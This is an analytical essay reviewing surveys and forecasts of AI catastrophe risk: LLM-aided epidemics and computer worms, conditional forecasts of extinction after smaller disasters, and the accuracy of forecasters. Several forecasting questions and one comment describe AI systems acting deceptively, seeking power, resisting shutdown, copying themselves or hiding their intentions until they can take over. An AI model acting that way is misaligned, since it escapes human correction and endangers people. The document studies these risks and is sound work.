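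The risks overlap. Suppose a company that fears losing to a rival releases a model without enough testing, and criminals use it to shut down power grids in several countries. That disaster could fall under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, called competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in an interview with Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

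The experts also handled such overlaps differently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another thought a lack of transparency does harm only through other risks, and gave it a low chance of causing harm. Their answers can't be combined without knowing which harms each expert counted elsewhere.

### How summaries have blurred the findings

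Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or of mass harm "that could kill millions". The estimates behind this claim, 21.5% and 21.0%, include outcomes in which nobody dies. Axios reported that the chances stayed above 10% with mitigations, but this is true of only three of the five risks it lists. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, and the estimate for false information fell to 10% or less.

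International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) claims in the rest of its headline that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. This misreads an average probability as a share of people. A mean of 21.5% could come from 120 experts who all answered 21.5%, or from about 26 who were certain of catastrophe and 94 who ruled it out. On the project's own website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings* could lead readers to the same mistake, because it labels its bars as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", although nobody had to choose a single level.

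In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, describes the finding as at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI within five years. He lists deaths, financial losses or the collapse of democracy as possible outcomes, so the release does not claim a 10% chance of a million deaths. But it reduces 18 separate ratings to one number that readers could easily mistake for the experts' overall estimate. Someone who gave a 21.5% probability to catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone would, to be consistent, have to give at least that probability to catastrophe from AI in general.

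*[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a forum post about the study, keeps the risks separate and describes catastrophic outcomes as ones that "could include" more than a million deaths. Neil Thompson, the director of MIT FutureTech, said in the press releases that the nuclear and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. This is surely true of a 10% chance of a million deaths, but less obviously true of a 10% chance that five years of scams will cost the world $100 billion, which at least one expert counted as the same level of harm.

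## Forecasts of epidemics aided by language models

For the epidemic study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. This question was much narrower than the one given to the Delphi experts, who had to fit ten types of harm into one rating. According to TIME, the institute collected answers from 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025.

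The experts included heads of molecular biology laboratories, think-tank researchers and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the 46, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 only in biosecurity and 8 only in laboratory work. The institute invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Only about 3% took part, so self-selection could be substantial.

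### The forecasts for 2028

Participants first estimated the risk without assuming anything about AI, then again under 13 hypothetical scenarios for what language models could do by early 2026. In one, a model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virology experiments. In another, AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

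The yearly figures below are the experts' medians from *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The last column converts them to ten-year risks.

| Scenario | Risk in 2028 | Risk over ten years at the same yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption (baseline) | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
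| The same, with model safeguards and DNA screening | 0.4% | 3.9% |

The superforecasters' results were similar to the experts', unlike in the XPT. The two groups may find it easier to agree about a specific event three years away than about AI's effects over a century.

The last row assumes that AI companies keep their models' weights private, so that nobody can download a model and remove its protections, and that they add defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse. It also assumes that major economies require sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to check their customers and orders.

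The 0.4% forecast is for the influenza scenario, as is the 1.25% above it. TIME reports the 0.4% without naming the scenario, so readers may wrongly compare it with the better-known 1.5%. In that scenario, the safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds to the risk. This is a large effect, but the forecast assumes that both measures are adopted and doesn't estimate how likely that is.

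### What a narrower question gains

The difference between participants' forecasts with and without a given AI ability shows how much they thought the ability affected the risk of an epidemic, so they didn't have to decide whether AI "caused" one.

The baseline also makes the other answers easier to interpret. Someone who tends to give high numbers will probably do so in both forecasts, so the fivefold increase may be more trustworthy than either the 0.3% or the 1.5%. The baseline is itself a forecast rather than a historical frequency, and it already includes whatever help participants expected AI to give by 2028.

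A third advantage is that anyone with access to a model and the test can check whether the condition has come true. Checking for "rapid AI progress" would first require agreement on what it means. The forecast of the epidemic itself remains very hard to check. The chance of a year without an epidemic is 99.7% if the risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%, so the absence of one in 2028 would barely help to show which estimate was better.

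The study covers only epidemics, so it leaves out every other way AI could kill 100,000 people. Its threshold also doesn't distinguish an epidemic that kills 100,000 people from one that kills 100 million.

### From a yearly rate to a ten-year risk

The ten-year figures in the table come from the same method as the earlier 25-year example. For a yearly risk *r*:

Ten-year risk = 1 − (1 − *r*)^10

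At 0.3% a year, the formula gives 1 − 0.997^10, or about 3.0%, almost the same as multiplying by ten. At 1.5% a year, the formula gives 14.0%, while multiplying by ten gives 15%. Multiplying overstates the risk because it counts a decade with two epidemics twice.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year until an epidemic happens. The participants forecast only 2028, so they didn't make this assumption, and it is doubtful for a risk that depends on AI. If the risk stayed at 0.3% for five years and then rose to 1.5% for five, the ten-year total would be 1 − (0.997^5 × 0.985^5), or about 8.7%. Better vaccines or stricter screening could instead lower the risk.

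Uncertainty about the rate also matters, though less. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 3%. The average is 1.5%, but the ten-year risk is half of 26.3%, or about 13.1%, rather than the 14.0% implied by a known yearly risk of 1.5%.

### The virology test

Most participants thought AI would not match the best team on the virology test until after 2030. In April 2025, two months after the survey closed, SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit, announced that the best models could already outperform virologists with doctorates. OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team. Seth Donoughe, who ran the tests at SecureBio and co-wrote the epidemic study, had been working on them without the forecasters' knowledge. Models could probably also give strong answers to long questions about biological threats, another ability in the survey.

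TIME based its headline, "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely", on experts' estimate that the risk would be 1.5% if models passed the test, which they had.

As with LEAP's scenarios, a consistent forecaster's baseline is an average of the risks with and without the ability, weighted by the chance of each case. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the ability can give the ability at most a 20% chance of arriving by early 2026, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If they give it a 5% chance, their risk without it must be about 0.24%. If they then learn only that models have passed the test, they should raise their forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%.

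In practice, people learn other things at the same time. Companies may have added safeguards, or new experiments may show that a model with a high test score gives a novice little practical help. People also struggle to imagine events they consider very unlikely. A participant who expected the result after 2030 may have pictured a system much more capable than o3, one that could also guide a beginner through the laboratory work. The 1.5% would then be a forecast for that imagined system.

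The participants' mistake about timing, one of several cases in which forecasters underestimated AI progress, suggests that many of these biologists didn't know what current models could do. Their conditional forecast of 1.5% depended partly on that knowledge. But the mistake doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because a person can misjudge when a capability will arrive and still be right about its consequences.

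### A laboratory trial and a second panel

TIME reported that the institute planned to ask the same experts again, but the update it has since published used a differently composed panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* how these 77 people forecast the result of a laboratory trial and revised their estimates of epidemic risk after learning the result.

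Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several mid-2025 language models, some of which lacked their usual biosecurity safeguards. Participants had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% in the group with language models.

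The median forecaster had expected 12% and 27%. Here forecasters had overestimated AI, or at least how much it helps beginners in the laboratory. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, but the differences between the groups weren't statistically significant.

The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one. With 153 people, the two percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8. Access to the models could therefore have more than doubled a novice's chance of success, but a fivefold increase would fit the result poorly.

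Before learning the result, the panel gave a median probability of 0.3% that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. The definition covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate releases. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. At constant rates, those two yearly risks become about 0.05% and 9.6% over ten years, so the answers range from a danger that people could almost ignore to one they would consider among the world's most urgent problems.

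The second panel's 0.3% matches the first panel's baseline, even though Active Site didn't approach the institute about the trial until August 2025, months after models had passed the virology test. If the second panel had shared the first panel's conditional forecast and known about the test, its median should have been near 1.5%. The alternative financial threshold should, if anything, have raised it. Perhaps the second panel was less worried from the start, trusted the companies' safeguards or had not heard about the test. It may also have thought that troubleshooting questions were a poor guide to what a novice can do. Only a repeat survey of the first panel could show whether its members changed their forecasts as they had said they would.

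Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The range of answers also narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues attribute this to the trial and to participants seeing each other's forecasts, but seeing others' forecasts can produce agreement without making anyone more accurate.

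The panel also considered a repeat of the trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with language models succeeded and only 5% of the others did, the panel's median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the first panel's 1.25% for a world in which half of non-experts can make influenza virus. Completing three core tasks falls short of making a virus, but both panels thought that widespread practical skill would raise the risk about fourfold. Neither panel expected such skill to become widespread soon. The second panel's median forecast for the success rate with language models was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

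### A similar study of computer worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to apply the same approach to cyberattacks. A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself. In July and August 2025, 13 superforecasters and 8 cybersecurity experts estimated the chance that at least one data-destroying worm attack would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026.

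They then assumed a study had found that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to write the powerful attack code such worms need, given three months of full-time work. They also assumed that anyone could download the AI model and use it without safeguards. The experts' median rose 3.5-fold to 41% and the superforecasters' tripled to 15%, which implies baselines of about 12% and 5%.

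The study had a historical record to compare with the forecasts for computer worms, but not for human-caused epidemics. Halstead and Righetti count two attacks since 2009 that did at least $1 billion of damage, WannaCry (about $1 billion) and NotPetya (about $10 billion), and calculate a yearly risk of about 13%. Only NotPetya meets the survey's threshold. One attack in about 16 years is a rate of about 6% a year, which is close to the superforecasters' baseline and half the experts' baseline.

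A constant rate of 13% a year implies a ten-year risk of about 75%, but this record also suggests that the rate was not constant. Both attacks happened in 2017, within months of a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and they used the leaked code. The risk was probably low for years and then very high for a few months. The release of an AI model that could write such code might raise the risk just as suddenly.

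Participants also divided their probability among ranges of total yearly damage. Their answers implied average yearly losses of about $15 billion for the median expert and $10 billion for the median superforecaster, even without better AI. Halstead and Righetti find this implausible, because history suggests about $1 billion. The averages are high partly because the median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds at least $1 billion. As with the Delphi study's five levels, a small probability in the top category can account for most of the result.

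The 41% figure is a rough guide at best because it comes from a small convenience sample of experts, some of whom had commented on drafts. Its threshold is also lower, at $10 billion compared with LEAP's $100 billion.

The median expert expected AI to reach the assumed ability in the early 2030s, and the median superforecaster around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call those dates conservative because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that wrote working attacks on the Firefox browser 181 times. An earlier model had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts using the same flaws. They don't think the condition has been met, partly because Anthropic had not released Mythos publicly without strong safeguards, but they can't rule out that a freely downloadable version would meet it.

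Participants were less sure about safeguards than the biologists had been. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that keeping the model private, or giving trusted defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk compared with unrestricted release. Individuals disagreed widely about how much. Software companies need the same ability as attackers to find and fix their own flaws, so restricting it can weaken defence as well as attack.

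## What a smaller AI disaster would imply about extinction

Forecasters in the epidemic study assumed that AI had reached some ability and then estimated the chance of a disaster. In two earlier projects at the Forecasting Research Institute, participants assumed that a disaster or some other alarming event had already happened and then estimated the chance that AI would wipe out humanity. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes one project, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the other. The two projects' results aren't independent, because all eight superforecasters and many of the experts who answered the conditional trees survey also took part in the other project.

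Researchers often use the term "warning shot" for a smaller AI disaster that comes before a much larger one. "Warning disaster" is a plainer name.

### How the conditional trees study worked

McCaslin and colleagues began by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. The interviewees estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which the XPT defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. They then named events that would change that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The team offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most useful questions, and turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions.

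A conditional tree is a diagram of such events. It splits in two at each event, with one estimate of extinction risk if the event happens and another if it doesn't.

Two small groups made careful forecasts on a shortlist of the questions, mostly in 2023. The eight superforecasters were all sceptics who put the risk of extinction below 1%, with an average of 0.25%. The 11 experts were worried about AI and put the risk at 16.8% on average. The experts had less time, so each answered only three or six questions, and each question was answered by four to six experts. The team found the experts mainly through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement.

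With groups chosen this way, nobody can tell whether a difference between them comes from forecasting skill, technical knowledge or the opinions they started with.

### Value of information

The study ranked questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their estimate of something else. This value depends on both how likely an event is and how alarming it would be.

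Suppose Maria puts the risk of extinction at 2%. She thinks a failed safety test has a 20% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 6%. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 1% if the test doesn't fail, because 20% of 6% plus 80% of 1% is 2%. On average, she expects her estimate to move by 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.6 percentage points. An attempted coup by an AI would raise her estimate to 50%, but she gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance, so her expected movement is about 0.1 points. She therefore expects to learn much more from finding out whether the safety test fails, even though a coup would change her estimate more.

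McCaslin and colleagues used a logarithmic measure instead of percentage points. They expressed each result as a share of the most a person could learn, which is the amount they would learn by finding out whether extinction will happen. On that scale, the safety test scores 8% for Maria and the coup scores 1.3%.

This measure helps in deciding which events to watch for. The relative risk shows more directly what a disaster would imply if it happened. It is the probability of extinction if the event happens, divided by the probability before anyone knows whether it will. In Maria's forecast, the relative risk is 3 for the failed test and 25 for the coup.

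### A million deaths and an ineffective response

Among the superforecasters, the question with the highest value of information described a disaster with a death toll. It had three conditions:

- By 2050, AI systems kill more than 1 million people in a single incident, or in related incidents within one year.
- A panel of experts judges that no human in control of those systems intended the deaths.
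- Within two years, a panel judges that the world's response has reduced the chance of a similar incident over the next three years by less than 10%.

The seven superforecasters who answered gave this an average probability of 6%, and their average relative risk was 23. Experts did not get the question because the team added it in a later survey for superforecasters only.

The group's probability that AI will kill a million people should be higher than 6%, because that figure leaves out deliberate attacks and any disaster that leads to effective action.

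The condition about the response matters even more for interpreting the 23. The best reason to think a disaster might make extinction less likely is that people would respond to it, but in this question they respond badly. The relative risk therefore applies to a world where AI has killed a million people and people have done almost nothing useful about it. McCaslin and colleagues have no comparable figure for a disaster followed by strict new safeguards.

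Another question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would shut a large number of people out of an important part of life, even if no one died. Freezing the assets of 1% of the population for a year would count, as would preventing 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The question also covered restrictions on travel, internet access, housing and jobs.

The expert who suggested the question had specified that the response to the disaster would be insufficient. The final wording dropped that condition, so forecasters had to judge for themselves how people would react.

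The table compares these two questions with two others about alarming AI behaviour. The fourth column gives the highest relative risk a person could consistently hold if they gave the event the superforecasters' average probability.

| Event | Superforecasters' probability | Superforecasters' relative risk | Highest possible for one person | Experts' probability | Experts' relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
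| AI unintentionally kills over 1 million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6% | 23 | 16.7 | Not asked | Not asked |
| AI blocks many people's access to money, voting, movement or other essentials by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 6.3 | 37% | 1.9 |
| A leading company's AI appears to have acted deceptively, by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 3.1 | 66% | 1.1 |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 54% | 1.4 |

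### Averages that no single person could hold

Three of the superforecasters' average relative risks are higher than the limit in the fourth column. The limit follows from a simple rule. The probability of extinction must be at least as high as the probability that the event and extinction both happen:

P(extinction) ≥ P(event) × P(extinction if the event happens)

Rearranging this gives:

Relative risk ≤ 1 ÷ P(event)

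Someone who gives an event a 16% chance can't have a relative risk above 6.25, because that event alone would then account for more extinction risk than they think exists. The group's mean can still be 13.4 without anyone being inconsistent, since someone who thinks the event is very unlikely can have a much higher relative risk and raise the mean.

In this case, the high average relative risk comes from one superforecaster. McCaslin and colleagues report that this person gave the loss of access a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a hundredfold increase. The other seven gave the event an average chance of 18%, and their relative risks averaged about 1. Three of them would not have changed their extinction estimates, and one would have lowered theirs. The mean relative risk across all eight is about 13.4.

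Seven of the eight superforecasters did not think such an event would multiply the risk of extinction by anything close to 13, so the mean does not describe what superforecasters generally believe. McCaslin and colleagues defend the mean because one unusual person in a small sample may represent a real minority in a larger population. That is a fair reason to report the unusual answer, but it is better to report it separately.

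The person who gave the unusual answer had answered very differently about two months earlier, when the superforecasters spent roughly a minute on each question. Based on those earlier answers, this question had only 1.8% of the maximum value of information, compared with 25% in the main survey, although the wording was the same. Across all the questions about 2030, the superforecasters' quick and careful ratings were almost uncorrelated.

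The relative risk of 23 for a million deaths also depends mainly on one person. If the other six superforecasters had not changed their estimates, the seventh would have needed a relative risk of about 156 to produce that average. The ratings for this question were more stable, at 6.8% of the maximum in the quick round and 6.3% in the careful one.

### Combinations of events

In early 2024, McCaslin and colleagues asked the superforecasters about every combination of four events. These were the million deaths with an ineffective response, the loss of access, the attempt to disable a power-seeking AI, and a panel of experts judging that a virus able to threaten human extinction could soon be made cheaply. Seven answered, and their average estimate of extinction risk had by then risen to 0.94%, mostly because one of them had raised theirs from 1% to 4.2%.

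If both the million deaths and the expert warning about viruses happened, the group put the risk of extinction at 6.21%, or 6.6 times its starting estimate. If all four events happened, its estimate rose to about 10%, or 10.7 times the starting estimate. If none happened, its estimate fell to about 0.3%.

These ratios are well below 23, even though they assume more bad news. One likely reason is that the researchers averaged people's probabilities before dividing. With this method, a person who goes from 0.1% to 10% adds about 10 percentage points to the total, rather than a ratio of 100, so someone with a tiny starting estimate can't dominate the result. The 6.6 figure describes the group as a whole better than 23 does.

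The sceptics would still expect humanity to survive. Even after all four events, their average estimate of extinction risk would be about 10%, lower than the 16.8% the worried experts started with.

The experts' relative risk of 1.9 for the loss of access is smaller, but it still represents a large change. Multiplying their average starting estimate of about 17% by 1.9 gives 32%, an increase of 15 percentage points. Because no probability can exceed 100%, a person who starts at 17% can reach a relative risk of at most about 6, while a person who starts at 0.25% could reach 400. Relative risks therefore tend to make sceptics look more responsive to bad news than people who are already worried.

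### Why a disaster can raise or lower the risk

A smaller AI disaster can change a forecast of extinction in two ways. If an AI killed a million people, that would be evidence that AI can be dangerous and that existing safeguards had failed. The disaster can also change what people do, by prompting laws, research or a halt to development.

To see how these effects combine, imagine 10,000 equally likely futures. In 1,000 of them, advanced AI is very hard to control, and in the other 9,000 it is easy. A warning disaster happens in 500 of the hard futures and 450 of the easy ones. If nobody reacted to these disasters, AI would cause extinction in a fifth of the hard futures and none of the easy ones.

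Now suppose that people's reaction to a disaster prevents half of the extinctions that would have followed it. Extinction then follows in 50 of the 950 futures with a warning disaster, or 5.3%. Another 100 of the hard futures without one end in extinction, so the overall risk is 150 in 10,000, or 1.5%. A forecaster who learned that a disaster had happened should therefore raise their estimate from 1.5% to 5.3%, even though the disaster made extinction less likely by prompting people to act. The disaster is evidence that this is a hard future, and that evidence raises the estimate more than the response lowers it.

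If the reaction prevented 95% of the later extinctions, only 5 of the 950 futures, or about 0.5%, would end in extinction. The overall risk of extinction would be 1.05%, so news of a disaster should halve the estimate.

How a smaller disaster would change someone's estimate of extinction risk also depends on what they already believe. Someone who is certain that AI is hard to control would learn nothing about that from a disaster, so only the response to it could change their estimate. A sceptic would learn much more about how hard AI is to control, and may raise their estimate even if they expect a strong response.

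A conditional forecast can reflect both what an event would cause and what it would reveal. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could have tried to estimate only the first, but think most considered both. They give the example of new AI regulations, which might make the world safer and yet raise a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, because they would suggest that governments had seen something frightening enough to act on. A relative risk of 1.9 therefore does not necessarily mean that a disaster would itself increase the chance of extinction.

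### Will Aldred's objection

In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional trees study, Will Aldred questioned the experts' answers about the loss of access. The summary's diagram implied that they thought extinction was more than twice as likely with this warning as without it. Aldred agreed that a warning would suggest a more dangerous world, but argued that it might also lead politicians, AI companies and the public to take the risk much more seriously. Aldred thought it was far from obvious which effect would be larger, and was surprised by the experts' apparent confidence.

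Aldred also noted that the most dangerous AI systems might be good at hiding their intentions until they could no longer be stopped, and so would give no warning. If so, a visible disaster might be evidence of a clumsier and less dangerous kind of AI.

The researchers replied that very few experts had answered. They also suggested that people might not react strongly to AI freezing bank accounts or blocking votes, or that society might find such harm especially hard to recover from. They pointed out that worried participants in the institute's other project had considered "escalating warning shots" that killed many people or did great damage, and had lowered their estimates of extinction risk, mostly for the reason Aldred gave.

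The reply is reasonable, but the other project's results are more mixed than it suggests.

### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

The other project was the adversarial collaboration that followed the XPT. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI.

Participants estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term covers both extinction and a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below 1 million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. During the project, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

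Rosenberg and colleagues looked for events before 2030 that would change participants' minds. They collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and forecasts that took about an hour on a few of the most promising ones. Both formats covered a pair of AI disasters with large and increasing death tolls.

Each cell in the table is a separate median. The researchers calculated the risk without the event from each person's other answers.

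| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' probability | Sceptics' risk if it happens / if not | Worried group's probability | Worried group's risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating disasters, ten-minute forecast | 0.2% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 9% | 37% / 23.3% |
| Escalating disasters, one-hour forecast | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% | 5% | 17% / 23.4% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
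| Declared war between major powers lasting at least a year | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |

When the worried group assumed that escalating disasters would occur, its estimate rose from about 23% to 37% in the ten-minute forecast but fell to 17% in the one-hour forecast. The researchers' reply to Aldred mentioned only the 17% estimate.

The longer forecast probably deserves more weight, because people had more time to think about how governments would respond. But the questions may have differed in wording, and medians of at most 11 answers can change a lot when one or two people change their minds. These results don't establish whether a deadly disaster would raise or lower worried experts' estimates of extinction risk.

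Some of these participants thought a strong public response could reduce the risk. Six of the 11 lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them gave the reaction to recent AI progress as a reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were paying much more attention to AI. One participant went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or halt in AI research seemed more likely. This encouraging response came without a disaster, which would also have given them bad news about AI's dangers.

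The sceptics raised their estimates by a factor of 3 in the short forecast and 13 in the long one. They generally believed that AI was unlikely to do great harm by 2030 and that society would respond well to early signs of danger. Two disasters, the second deadlier than the first, would suggest that both beliefs were wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments about AI but said they would change their minds if they saw dangerous behaviour in the real world. In the conditional trees study, the most informative questions for superforecasters were likewise about actual harm, while the most informative question for experts was whether anyone would have built a highly capable AI with reliably human-friendly goals by 2070. Both findings rest on very few people.

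In the one-hour estimates, the escalating disasters would narrow the gap between the groups from about 23 percentage points to about 16. But the sceptics gave the disasters only a 1 in 400 chance of happening, and the worried group gave them a 1 in 20 chance. Neither group expected such clear evidence to settle their dispute by 2030.

War between major powers raised the worried group's estimate to 40%, more than either version of the AI disasters did. Participants may have expected war to make cooperation on safety harder and to push countries into using AI weapons. If so, whether a disaster leads to cooperation or rivalry may matter more than how many people it kills.

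### When most of humanity dies

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked how likely AI is to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, a much higher death toll than the XPT's 10% threshold. The median estimate was 1% among the sceptics and 32% among the worried participants.

The researchers describe these forecasts as closer together than those for existential catastrophe. This is true of their ratio, since the worried group's estimate was 32 times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe. But the gap in percentage points was larger, at 31 rather than about 20.

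Dividing the medians gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought such a disaster was to end in extinction or leave civilisation unable to recover. The result is about 63% for the worried group (20% divided by 32%). For the sceptics it is 12% (0.12% divided by 1%), which implies that humanity would probably survive and recover. The calculation assumes that every existential catastrophe would involve killing 60% of people within five years, and a slower collapse wouldn't fit that assumption. The ratio of two medians also needn't equal the median of the individual forecasters' ratios.

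The worried group and the sceptics gave similar forecasts of a very bad outcome within a thousand years, but we can infer little about smaller disasters from those forecasts because they combine extinction with milder outcomes. The groups also expected events at very different times. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

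### A trillion dollars of damage before disempowerment

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021, divides the path to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, one of which is a smaller disaster. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming that all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of getting this far |
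|---|---|---|
| Building AI that can plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
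| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. Superforecasters who worked through the same steps arrived at a lower total than Carlsmith's.

On Carlsmith's original figures, $1 trillion of damage from power-seeking AI would raise the probability of permanent disempowerment from 5.4% to 40%, a relative risk of 7.4. This is the highest value the rule allows, 1 divided by the 13.5% probability of that damage. Carlsmith's estimate reaches the limit because disempowerment in his argument always involves at least $1 trillion of damage. The superforecasters in the conditional trees study could imagine extinction without the events they were considering, so their relative risks could fall below the limit.

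The 40% may include futures in which an AI does the first trillion dollars of damage while taking control of the world, so it shouldn't be read as the probability of disempowerment after a warning disaster. Carlsmith's figures imply that 135 of 1,000 futures have that much damage, and that 54 of those end in disempowerment. Suppose that in 30 of the 54, all the damage comes during the takeover. People would then see an earlier disaster in only 105 futures, of which 24, or about 23%, would end in disempowerment. If more of the 54 takeovers came without an earlier disaster, the chance of disempowerment after one would be lower still.

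## How accurate the forecasters have been

Only short-range forecasts have a track record so far, and the XPT collected many of them. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the forecasts with what happened.

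### Experts, superforecasters and two simple rules

Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. (One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average.) Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

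Individual participants were no more accurate than two rules that require no judgement, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

Losing to the no-change rule on questions about hydrogen prices doesn't show that a forecaster overestimates the risk of disaster. The rule gives an AI catastrophe a probability of zero every year, so its record on that question will be perfect until the year one happens.

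Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so the median did roughly as well as a participant at the 84th percentile. The median cancels much of the error when people err in different directions, which supports the XPT's and LEAP's choice to report medians. But there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat the trend. A median also can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, and most participants shared one about AI.

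### What they expected of AI

The table gives the probability that each group assigned to the results AI systems achieved. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages of text.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
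| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave the four results probabilities between 2.2 and 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did. Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four, and one surprise of this kind favours trusting the experts on AI progress by only about 2 or 4 to 1. If the results had been independent, the four ratios could be multiplied together, and someone who had trusted both groups equally would now favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

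The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

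In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. The two fields had different experts, but people who work on any technology may tend to expect a lot from it. If so, the AI experts' better forecasts may be due less to superior knowledge than to having chosen a technology that advanced quickly.

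### Faster progress and greater harm

Superforecasters may also have underestimated the danger, but the benchmark results don't show that they did. A forecast of catastrophe combines a judgement about what AI will be able to do with a judgement about what would happen as a result, and the 38 questions tested only the judgement about capabilities.

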